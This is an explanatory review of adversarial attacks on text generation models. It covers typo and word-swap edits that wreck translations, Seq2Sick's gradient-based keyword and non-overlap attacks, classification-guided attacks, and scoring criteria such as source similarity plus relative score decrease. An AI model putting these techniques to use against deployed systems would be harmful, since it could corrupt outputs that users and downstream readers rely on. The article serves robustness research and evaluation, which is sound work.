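# Adversarial examples for text generation: input edits that keep their meaning and damage the output

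## How text generation models work and what an adversarial example is

A text generation model turns one text into another, such as a French sentence into English, an article into a summary or a question into an answer. An adversarial example for such a model is an input that someone has edited to make the output unfaithful or uninformative without changing the input's meaning.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) give an example from French-to-English translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. The original sentence was "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", which a human translated as "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits." The model's translation was clumsy but on topic: "They direct it directly by engaging more cases." Michel and colleagues then made a typo in each of three words, writing "Ilss",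 "dierctement" and "engagaent". A French reader would recognize these as typos and keep reading, but the model's new output was "de plus.", two French words that convey none of the sentence's meaning.

### Tokens, embeddings and the probability of an output

Generation models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a vocabulary fixed in advance. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, shows how a Google translation system splits "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". Common words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones are split. A typing error is likely to change how a word splits, so the model may receive quite different tokens for a word that looks almost the same to a person. Older models with whole-word vocabularies replaced any word outside the vocabulary, including a misspelled one, with a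 single "unknown" token.

The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar contexts near each other, so nearness is a rough sign of related meaning, but Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that a word's neighbours often include its opposite, as with "fast" and "slow". Many attacks pick their replacement words from these neighbours.

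A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model has two parts. The encoder turns the input text (the source) into numbers, and the decoder writes the output text (the target) from them. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built both parts from LSTMs, networks that process one token after another. Their encoder compressed a whole sentence into 8,000 numbers, which were the decoder's only information about the sentence. The transformer, which later became the standard architecture, keeps a separate list of numbers for each source token, and its decoder can use all of these lists at every step.

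At each step the decoder gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. It adds one token to the output and repeats the step with that token as part of the context. For a source *x* and an output *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A special end token closes every output, which lets the model compare outputs of different lengths.

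A decoder that always picks the most likely next token can miss a more likely output overall. Jurafsky and Martin show this with an example that has only two words, "yes" and "ok", and an end token. The first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so the decoder starts with "yes". The most likely next token is then another "yes", with probability 0.4, whereas after "ok" a second "ok" has probability 0.7. The end token follows with certainty in both cases, so "yes yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "ok ok" has 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Translation systems usually avoid this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs (five to ten is common) and drops the weaker ones at each step.

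The source *x* appears in every factor of the product, so an edit to one source word can change the probability of every output token. A wrong token near the start also becomes context for all the tokens after it.

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama have a decoder but no separate encoder. The user's prompt takes the place of the source text, and the model continues it one token at a time, so the probability of the output is again a product of token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin call this conditional generation. One of their examples is a translation request, where the prompt contains both the instruction and the sentence to translate. Since these models also map an input text to an output, we can also ask whether an edit that keeps the prompt's meaning can ruin the output. The prompt may contain an instruction, a long document and a question, and someone could edit any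 of them.

### The definition from image classification

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on image classifiers, models that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a correctly labelled image *x* and a wrong label *l*. They looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* answer *l*:

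$$\text{minimize } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change over all the pixels, and the altered pixels must stay within the valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. It found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried on every network. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled all the altered copies "ostrich".

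Random noise does far less harm than changes found by a search. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. The distortions found by the search were about one sixteenth as large, yet the classifier they targeted got every digit wrong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approached the problem from the other side. They fixed the size of the change in advance and asked how much damage was possible within that bound. Their bound, ε, limits the largest change to any single pixel. They justified it by the precision of the data: an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than that. To find a damaging change *η* in one step, they used the fast gradient sign method:

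$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

*J* is the loss, which training reduces, for a model with parameters *θ* and a correct label *y*. The gradient ∇ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and the method changes every pixel by ε in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model with *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, these changes shift the model's internal sum by ε*mn*. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels, and even a small digit image has 784. With ε at 0.25 on such digits, a simple classifier was wrong 99.9% of the time. A maxout network, which is a stronger classifier, was wrong on 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is far above the 1/255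 threshold and easy to see, but the digits are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

The distance bound saves researchers from having to judge meaning. If a change is too small to see, such as making a pixel one percent brighter, the picture still shows the same thing and its label is still correct. Text has no equally small change. The smallest edit alters a whole character, and Michel and colleagues note that readers generally notice even that. Text also lacks a standard distance. Researchers can count changed words, much as they count changed pixels, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that two edits with the same count can differ completely, since one may swap in a similar word and the other a contrary one.

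### What an attacker can see and what an attacker wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. As with images, the attacker uses the gradient to find changes that raise the loss, but cannot add a small number to a word as they could to a pixel. One backward pass estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the loss, and the attacker swaps in the real word or misspelling with the highest estimate. Michel and colleagues chose their French typing errors this way. The estimate assumes that the model is roughly linear around the original input. Roth and colleagues doubt that this assumption usually holds, but report that the search tends to succeed anyway.

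In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can submit an edited input, look at the result and edit again, or can build the example on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also causes errors in the target model. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between six digit classifiers and found that one model's examples caused an error of 2% to 87.1% on another, depending on the pair.

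Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack seeks an output that is worse by the attacker's chosen score. A targeted attack seeks a particular word or answer in the output. Roth and colleagues illustrate the targeted kind with an English-to-German example from Wallace and colleagues, who wanted the token "22°C" to appear in the translation. The model translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly. After they changed 100°F to 102°F, the German translation gave the temperature as over 22°C, a comfortable room temperature. The edit changes the stated temperature, and Roth and colleagues accept that a strict rule about keeping the meaning would exclude it.

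The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets its criterion for success. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so the criterion is obvious, but for a generation model the attacker has to choose one, such as the presence of a certain word in the output or a drop in quality past some threshold. Two attacks with success rates of 80% may therefore have done very different amounts of damage if their criteria differ.

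### Scores for the output

Most untargeted attacks measure damage with a score that compares the output with a reference, a human-written text for the same input. Three of the common scores count overlap:

- BLEU, long the usual score in translation, takes the share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares and penalizes outputs that are too short. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the best system of Sutskever and colleagues reached 34.8 from English to French, against 33.3 for an older phrase-based system.
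- ROUGE is the usual score for summaries. It counts shared words, shared word pairs or the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and its original emphasis is on how much of the reference the output recovers.
- chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words, and commonly gives recall (how much of the reference appears in the output) twice the weight of precision (how much of the output appears in the reference).

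Jurafsky and Martin compute a small chrF score by hand. The reference is "witness for the past," and the output is "witness of the past,". They ignore spaces, keep the comma and use only single characters and pairs. All 17 characters of the output occur in the reference, and so do 13 of its 16 pairs, which gives an average precision of 0.906. In the other direction, the output covers 17 of the reference's 18 characters and 13 of its 17 pairs, for an average recall of 0.855. Then

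$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5 \times 0.906 \times 0.855}{4 \times 0.906 + 0.855} \approx 0.86$$

Three of the four words in the same pair match, but the two texts share no run of four words, so their BLEU score is zero unless one smooths the counts. BLEU is therefore more useful over a whole test set than on one sentence. None of the three scores measures meaning directly, so a good paraphrase can score low, and an output with one wrong but decisive word can score high.

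Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it needs no reference output. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The toy output "ok ok" has probability 0.28 over three tokens, counting the end token, so its perplexity is about 1.5. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Attack researchers often compute perplexity on the edited input, since a sharp rise suggests that the edit made the text unnatural.

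### Who edits the input, and why

In testing, the developers have full access to the model and edit the inputs themselves to find its failures before users do. The typing errors in the French example resemble those that ordinary users make.

In a security setting, the editor is an outsider who controls some of the text the model processes. Wang and colleagues describe shops and apps that score products by running customer reviews through a classifier. Someone could word reviews to smear a competitor or promote poor goods. With a generation model, the outsider could be someone who writes a document that another person will summarize with the model, or who owns a web page that the model consults for an answer. Such people often have only black-box access, but anyone can read a model's parameters if its developer has published them.

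Developers also use adversarial examples for adversarial training, in which they edit training inputs, keep the original correct outputs and train the model on the resulting pairs. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a maxout network, its error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high. With text, an edit that changes the meaning of the source makes the original translation wrong, so the model trains on an incorrect pair. When Michel and colleagues trained French-to-English models only on edited inputs, chrF on ordinary test sentences dropped from 55.67 to 53.39 with unrestricted word swaps, but only to 55.60 with misspellings that left the word recognizable.

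## Why the definition used for classifiers does not carry over

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the picture looks the same but the label changes. Neither condition has a direct counterpart for a model that writes text, so the first researchers to attack such models had to define success themselves.

### What changes when the output is a text

A text model has no short list of labels. If every possible output counted as its own label, a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens would allow about 10⁹² labels for outputs of 20 tokens, and an attack would succeed by changing any one token. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on translation and summarization models, left this goal out of its experiments because its method could easily reach 100% success, perhaps by changing only a word such as "the" or "a". *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an attack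 on speech transcription, also set the goal aside, because an attacker gains little when "test sentence" comes out as "test sentense".

An input can also have many correct outputs. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that writes captions for photographs. For one photograph, its top captions included "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and "A stop sign on the corner of a street". An edit that moved the model from the first caption to the second would change the word in every position after the first without damaging the output.

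Harm also comes in degrees. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, consider "attack them" a far more harmful translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle", though both are entirely wrong. A translation can also lose an adjective and remain usable. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, describe translation as classification with infinitely many labels, but they still use a graded measure of damage, the share of its BLEU or chrF score that a translation loses.

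The hardest difference to handle is that a changed input may require a changed output. Labels are coarse, so a negative film review stays negative if someone swaps the director's name, but its translation must contain the new name. Michel and colleagues give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A model that translates both sentences correctly produces two very different outputs.

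Image researchers avoid this problem by making changes too small to see, which is not possible with text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the definition of an attack into a goal for the model's output and constraints on the edit, such as preserving meaning or grammar. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, whatever the model then writes.

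### Seq2Sick and its two goals

Cheng and colleagues chose two goals stricter than "any change" and defined both on the output alone. In their non-overlapping attack, the new output must differ from the original at every position. In their targeted keyword attack, the new output must contain every word from a list the attacker chooses. They illustrate the second goal with a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. Replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) in the German translation reverses the meaning.

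Both goals become loss functions through the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit of word *y* at output position *t*, and let $s_t$ be the word that the model originally wrote there. For an output of *M* words, the non-overlapping loss is

$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

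Each term is the original word's logit minus the highest logit of any other word, with a floor at −ε. If the original word has a logit of 7 and the best alternative has 5, the term is 2. If an edit changes these to 4 and 6, the difference is −2, and the alternative now ranks higher. Because of the floor, increasing the alternative's lead beyond ε doesn't lower the term further, so the search can focus on positions where the original word still leads.

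The keyword loss works in the opposite direction. For a list *K* of keywords $k_i$, it is

$$L_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{i=1}^{|K|} \min_{t} \left\{ m_t\left( \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\right\}\right)\right\}$$

The inner part measures how far the score of keyword $k_i$ falls below that of the top-scoring word at position *t*. The minimum over *t* selects the position where this gap is smallest, so the attacker does not have to specify where the keyword should appear.

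The mask $m_t$ keeps two keywords from competing for the same position. Without it, both could score highly there, which would make the loss small although only one of them can appear. The mask sets the value to infinity at any position where a keyword already has the highest score, so the remaining keywords must go elsewhere. Taken literally, the printed formula would also block the keyword with the highest score, but the accompanying text applies the mask only to the others. The mask in Chen and colleagues' captioning attack, which shares four authors with Seq2Sick and has nearly the same loss, also applies only to the other keywords.

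### The search for an edit

The attacker also has to find real words that reduce the loss. Cheng and colleagues first considered moving the word embeddings freely and replacing each with the nearest real word at the end. On 100 news sentences this never produced the keywords, because the nearest real word was often far from the point found by the search.

They used projected gradient descent instead. Each round takes a step that reduces the loss and then moves every embedding back to that of a real word. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ as the embedding of input word *i*, $\delta_i$ as its change and *W* as the set of real word embeddings, they minimized

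$$L(\mathbf{X}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\mathbf{w} \in W} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i + \delta_i - \mathbf{w} \rVert_2$$

subject to every $\mathbf{x}_i + \delta_i$ belonging to *W*. The middle term is a group lasso. It treats all the numbers in one word's embedding as a group and pushes whole groups to exactly zero, which leaves most words untouched. The squared penalty common in image attacks would allow a small change to almost every embedding, and most of the sentence would turn into other words. The last term keeps the search near real words between projections.

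Neither penalty measures meaning. The group lasso limits how many words change and how far they move in the model's embedding space. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words close together in that space do not necessarily mean the same thing.

Their targets were two LSTM models, one that condensed news sentences into headlines and one that translated English into German. The headline inputs came from the Gigaword, DUC2003 and DUC2004 collections. The table gives the results for Gigaword, whose inputs averaged 30.1 words, and for translation, whose inputs averaged 11.5.

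| Goal | Gigaword: success | Gigaword: words changed | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On DUC2003 and DUC2004, the non-overlapping attack succeeded on 85.2% and 84.2% of sentences, changing an average of 2.90 and 2.50 words, a small part of a 30-word news sentence. The translation inputs were much shorter, so the same attack replaced about three words in ten, and the attack with three keywords replaced nearly half.

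### Successes without a mistake by the model

The non-overlapping test compares outputs position by position, so shifting the output by one word is enough to pass it. The model summarized one news sentence as "milosevic orders army back to barracks". If an edit had made it write "president milosevic orders army back to barracks", the two headlines would differ at every position but still report the same event.

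In a similar published example from translation, Cheng and colleagues changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water". The German output went from "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) to "Kinder sind in der Wasser", followed by a hyphen and a marker for an unknown word. "Wasser" appears in both outputs, one place later in the second, and "Kinder" correctly translates "children". The new translation is bad, but no translator could have translated the new sentence well, and the original translation had already left out the splashing.

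The Milosevic example has a different weakness. The source reported that Milosevic had ordered troops back to barracks and "may well avoid an attack by the alliance". After the edit replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the model wrote "nato may not attack kosovo". This output is close to the second half of the source, which the edit did not change. The test counts the edit as a success because it compares the new output with the model's first output, not with what the source supports.

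Another example is closer to a real failure. The source said that flooding on the Yangtze "remains serious although water levels on parts of the river decreased". The attack changed "on" to "that" and "remains" to "becomes". These edits made the grammar worse, but a reader would still understand that the flooding was serious. The headline changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river", which suggests the opposite. The test gives this case the same mark as the other two.

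Keyword attacks can succeed by putting the keyword's meaning into the source. To get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a German translation, the attack changed "wearing swim trunks jump" to "wearing dog Leon comes". To get "police arrest" into a headline, it changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", and "police arrest" is a fair paraphrase of detectives apprehending someone. Cheng and colleagues saw this as a weakness of the model. They argued that the inserted words tend to occur with the keywords in the training data, and that the model fails to pick out the words it should attend to.

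Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They ran Seq2Sick's keyword attack on an English-to-Chinese transformer and used a bilingual dictionary to check whether the edit had added an English translation of the Chinese keyword. The attack succeeded on 59.17% of sentences, but in 44.22% of those successes the edit had added such a translation. Excluding them leaves a success rate of about 33%, which may still be too high because the dictionary check does not detect other changes of meaning.

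Similarity scores can also fail to reveal the problem. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) used Seq2Sick to make a model include the word "programme" in a French translation. The attack changed "rescue package" to "rescue Programs", and the model wrote "programmes de sauvetage", which is correct. Across the successful attacks in this setting, the edited sentences had an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals. A high score is appropriate in this example because the two phrases mean much the same thing, and the model translated both properly.

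To show that their edits preserved meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 DUC2003 sentences through an online sentiment classifier before and after the attack, and only 2.2% changed class. But sentiment is a poor guide to who did what in a news report. A sentence about food shortages can be equally negative whether its subject is North Korea or "north detectives".

They also measured perplexity and concluded that the edits had kept the original syntax. On DUC2003, the non-overlapping attack raised perplexity only from 102.02 to 114.02, but the attack with two keywords more than tripled it, to 352.12, which is consistent with the garbled wording of the examples.

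### Are text generators harder to attack than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues concluded that seq2seq models are inherently more robust than image classifiers, and gave two reasons. First, the input consists of separate words, so a reader can notice even a single change. Second, the output can be almost any sequence of words, so forcing a model to produce one particular sentence is much harder than forcing a classifier to choose one of 10 or 1,000 labels. The model may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

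Attacks on models that take images or sound and produce text are evidence against the second reason. Chen and colleagues made the captioning model write a complete caption of their choice for 95.8% of 1,000 photographs, using changes that people could not see. The model captioned the altered photograph of the stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The result shows that a vast output space does little to stop an attacker from forcing a sentence that the model can write. It does not show that every sentence is reachable, because the target captions were ones that the model had written for other photographs.

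In speech transcription, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. They counted only exact matches and succeeded every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Each extra character in the target required the added sound to be only about 0.1 decibels louder. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the changes well enough to pass a test with human listeners and still reached 100% success on full-sentence targets.

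A large output space even helps an attacker who has no particular sentence in mind, because there are more ways for the output to be wrong. Keyword attacks fall between this case and attacks that aim for a particular sentence, since the attacker chooses one word that must appear and leaves the rest open. This helps to explain why Seq2Sick almost always succeeded with one keyword.

The argument about discrete inputs is stronger. Morris and colleagues studied attacks on text classifiers, which take words as input but choose from only a few labels. They required replacement words and whole sentences to stay closer in meaning to the originals, and added a grammar checker. With these constraints, the success rate of a standard attack fell from over 80% to under 20%. Strict limits on word edits therefore hinder an attacker even when the model has few possible outputs. A better search might still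 find examples that this attack missed.

People notice an edit more easily when they can compare it with the original. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, replaced words with synonyms from a list and asked volunteers to identify the altered sentences. For English sentences, the volunteers were right 52% and 54% of the time, little better than guessing. A reader with both versions side by side would see the difference at once, but someone who receives a document usually has only one version.

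A general ranking of robustness would also need a common scale. Image attacks measure changes to pixels, while Seq2Sick counts changed words, and changing an image's label is a different goal from making three keywords appear in a headline. Cheng and colleagues' results show that some goals were hard to reach with one search method on LSTM models, but not how sequence-to-sequence models and image classifiers compare under equally strict conditions.

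### Bringing labels back

Another response to the missing label is to add one. Sarizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, pass the translation to a classifier that assigns it a class, such as positive or negative. For a translation model *T* and a classifier *F*, their attack, called ACT, seeks an edited source *x′* that stays close in meaning to the source *x* and satisfies

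$$F(T(x')) \neq F(T(x))$$

Replacing one good paraphrase with another in the output should not change the class, so it no longer counts as a success. Reversing the message counts even if only one word changes. In one example, the attack changed "one of the more irritating cartoons" to "one of the more distasteful cartoons", which is still a complaint, but in the German translation the cartoon became one of the "geschmackvollsten" (most tasteful). In another, the edits changed "in fact" to "in circumstance" and "uses" to "used", and the French model translated the unedited word "stale" as "stable".

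The classifier brings a new difficulty, because the attack may fool it instead of the translation model. One edited review read "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French translation was accurate, but the classifier labelled it positive. ACT therefore stops only when two conditions hold:

$$\text{BLEU}(y, y') < 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2$$

Here *y* and *y′* are the original and new translations, *z* is the correct class and *w′* contains the classifier's logits for the new translation. The first condition, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, requires the new translation to differ substantially from the original. The second requires a wrong class to have a clearly higher logit than the correct one. Sarizadeh and colleagues then judged success with a second classifier that they had not used in the search.

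On English film reviews translated into French, the stronger version of ACT changed the translation's sentiment class in 40.23% of cases. The rate was 2.14% for Seq2Sick, adapted to seek any worse translation, and 8.95% for an attack by Michel and colleagues that swaps words for their neighbours in embedding space. ACT had an advantage because it searched for class changes, which the test measured. Still, the low rates for the other two show that an attack can alter much of a translation's wording but rarely change its sentiment.

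Human annotators confirmed only some of ACT's successes. They labelled 80 translations from successful attacks, and the paper reports 71.3% agreement. It interprets this as agreement with the classifier, which would mean that the classifier was wrong on more than a quarter of them. However, one sentence in the paper describes the figure as agreement with the dataset's original labels. That would mean that most of the translations had kept their sentiment and the attack had mainly fooled the classifier.

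Checking only for a change of class also misses any error that leaves the class the same. A wrong date, name or dose can make a translation dangerous without affecting its sentiment or topic. Conversely, sentiment can change while the main facts stay correct. Raina and Gales developed a similar attack for sentiment alone, which moved the translation of a football report from 8% to 61% positive. The new translation no longer said that a defender had been unlucky to score an own goal, but it still reported the own goal and the final result correctly.

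An edit can also change the class of the source, in which case the translation's new class may be right. Sarizadeh and colleagues checked this with an English sentiment classifier and found that 72% of the edited reviews had kept their original class. The classifier was 92% accurate, so some of the other 28% may be its mistakes. When they required the source to keep its class, ACT's success rate fell from 40.23% to 33.92%, so most of the effect remained.

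However, the check can miss changes in meaning that leave the class the same. One review began by calling a film "nothing we haven't seen before from murphy". ACT changed "nothing" to "material", which made the film sound new. The review was favourable before and after the edit, so a sentiment classifier can label both versions correctly without detecting that one of the claims has reversed.

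## The two-sided definition and how an attack is scored

Michel and colleagues proposed a criterion that covers a text's whole meaning, not just its sentiment. An edit must keep the meaning of the source but destroy the meaning of the output. They reason that a good model gives equivalent outputs for inputs that mean the same thing, so if an edit keeps the meaning and the output still changes drastically, the model is at fault.

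The change from "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" shows why the first half of the definition is necessary. Researchers usually score the new translation against the reference for the original sentence, so a model loses points for translating "friendly" correctly. Judged by the output alone, this would count as a successful attack. Michel and colleagues observed that earlier work on attacking translation models, including Seq2Sick, had mostly evaluated only the output.

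### From two similarities to one score

The criterion calls for two measurements. Let *x* be the source and *x′* the edited source, and let *y* be the reference. The model translates *x* as $y_M$ and *x′* as $y'_M$. The first measurement is the source similarity $s_{\text{src}}(x, x')$, which is 1 if the two sources are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. The second is the relative score decrease, the share of its original quality that the translation loses:

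$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y'_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{tgt}}$ is the similarity between a translation and the reference. If a translation scores 60 before the edit and 45 after it, the decrease is 15/60, or 25%.

Dividing by the original score makes results comparable between languages. One model that Michel and colleagues tested had an average chrF of 57.49 when translating from French to English, and its Czech counterpart had 45.68. A loss of 12 points is 21% of the French score but 26% of the Czech one.

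The formula counts any improvement as zero, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 but also pushes averages upward. If a harmless rewording raises the score by 10% on half of the sentences and lowers it by 10% on the other half, the average decrease is 5%, although the translations have not become worse overall.

When a single number is needed, Michel and colleagues add the two measurements and call the sum the attack's success:

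$$S = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

The threshold is 1. Subtracting the source similarity from both sides of *S* > 1 gives

$$d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the source's meaning that the edit destroyed, so *S* exceeds 1 when the translation has lost more than the source has.

An unedited input has a source similarity of 1 and a decrease of 0, so its score is 1. Replacing the source with an unrelated sentence would ideally give a similarity of 0 and a decrease of 1, which also adds up to 1. An attack that averages less than 1 is therefore worse, on this scale, than leaving the text alone. Suppose readers rate the "friendly" edit's source similarity at 0.2, and the correct new translation loses 80% of its score. The sum is then 1.0, so the edit no longer counts as a success.

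### Choosing the words to replace

To test the criterion, Michel and colleagues needed an attack whose edits they could restrict in different ways. Theirs replaces whole words in the source so as to raise this loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x', y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\left(1 - p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Each term is the log probability that the model gets the next word wrong after writing everything before it correctly. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, the term is log 0.01, or −4.6. Lowering that probability to 0.5 raises the term to −0.7, but lowering it to 0.01 adds only another 0.7. The search therefore gains most from words the model was confident about and little from words it already gets wrong.

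Trying every replacement is expensive. A source of 20 words and a vocabulary of 40,000 give 800,000 possible single swaps, each of which would need its own run of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, an attack on text classifiers, avoided this with a first-order approximation, and Michel and colleagues adopted the idea. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the current word and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ that of a candidate, the swap changes the loss by approximately

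$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} L_{\text{adv}}$$

A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every position and every candidate. To make several substitutions, the attacker applies the best swap, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word is at (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is (2, −1). A candidate at (1.0, 0.5) differs by (0.5, 0), for an estimated gain of 1.0. A candidate at (0.5, −1.0) differs by (0, −1.5), for an estimated gain of 1.5, so the attack picks this more distant word. The estimate grows in proportion to distance, which favours distant words, but a first-order approximation is least reliable far from its starting point. Distant words are also less likely to be related in meaning.

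*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same approximation, a first-order expansion, to the log probability of a large language model's next token to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs.

Michel and colleagues compared three versions of their attack. The unconstrained version can use any word in the vocabulary. It replaced the first word of "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) with "construisant" (building).

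The nearest-neighbour version can use only the ten words closest to the original in the model's embedding space. This should keep the meaning closer and make the approximation more accurate, but every word has ten nearest neighbours, even if none is a synonym. In the same question, the replacement was "interrogez" (interrogate). HotFlip's much stricter rules for word swaps required a minimum similarity and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words such as "the". With these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly.

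The character-swap version exchanges two adjacent letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", and keeps the result only if the model's vocabulary does not contain it. If the word has three letters or fewer, or if no swap works, it repeats the last letter, as in "Ilss" from the example about troll lawsuits. A model with a whole-word vocabulary treats every such misspelling as "unknown", so the attack mostly amounts to choosing which words to erase.

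### Results for French to English

Michel and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to translate French, German and Czech into English. Each model had a version with a vocabulary of 40,000 whole words and a version that used parts of words. Attacks were allowed three substitutions per sentence, and chrF was used for both measurements. The table gives the results for the French LSTM with whole words, with *S* calculated from the two averages.

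| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative score decrease | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29% | 25.59% | 1.00 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 77.62% | 15.22% | 0.93 |
| Character swaps | 86.62% | 23.60% | 1.10 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the translations most, but it also removed about 26% of the source's similarity to the original, so its *S* is the same as for an unedited text. The neighbour attack preserved slightly more of the similarity and did much less damage. Character swaps removed only 13% of the similarity and did almost as much damage as the unconstrained attack.

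Character swaps scored highest in all twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. Their *S* ranged from 1.03 to 1.10, while the neighbour attack stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. The unconstrained attack exceeded 1 only once, by 0.005. Character swaps did less harm to models that read parts of words, since these receive fragments of a misspelled word instead of an unknown token. For the French LSTM, they lowered the output score by 19.75% when the model read parts of words and by 23.60% when it read whole words.

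Michel and colleagues also concluded that transformers were less robust than LSTMs to neighbour swaps. With whole-word vocabularies, the decrease for French was 15.22% with the LSTM and 18.59% with the transformer. For Czech, it was 15.00% and 20.74%. The French comparison is fair because source similarity was almost the same for both models. For Czech, source similarity was about three points lower with the transformer, so part of the extra damage came with a larger change to the source.

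These models are now old, and newer ones handle misspellings much better. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped letters in a growing share of the source words and measured translation quality with COMET, a learned metric. They fitted a line to the decline and extended it to estimate the loss if every word contained a swap. From French to English, a conventional model trained on one language pair would lose 66 points, while GPT-3.5 would lose 5.85. The two models scored within a quarter of a point of each other on clean text. The swaps were random, so the results do not show how much harm an attacker could do by searching for the worst ones.

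### How well chrF agrees with readers

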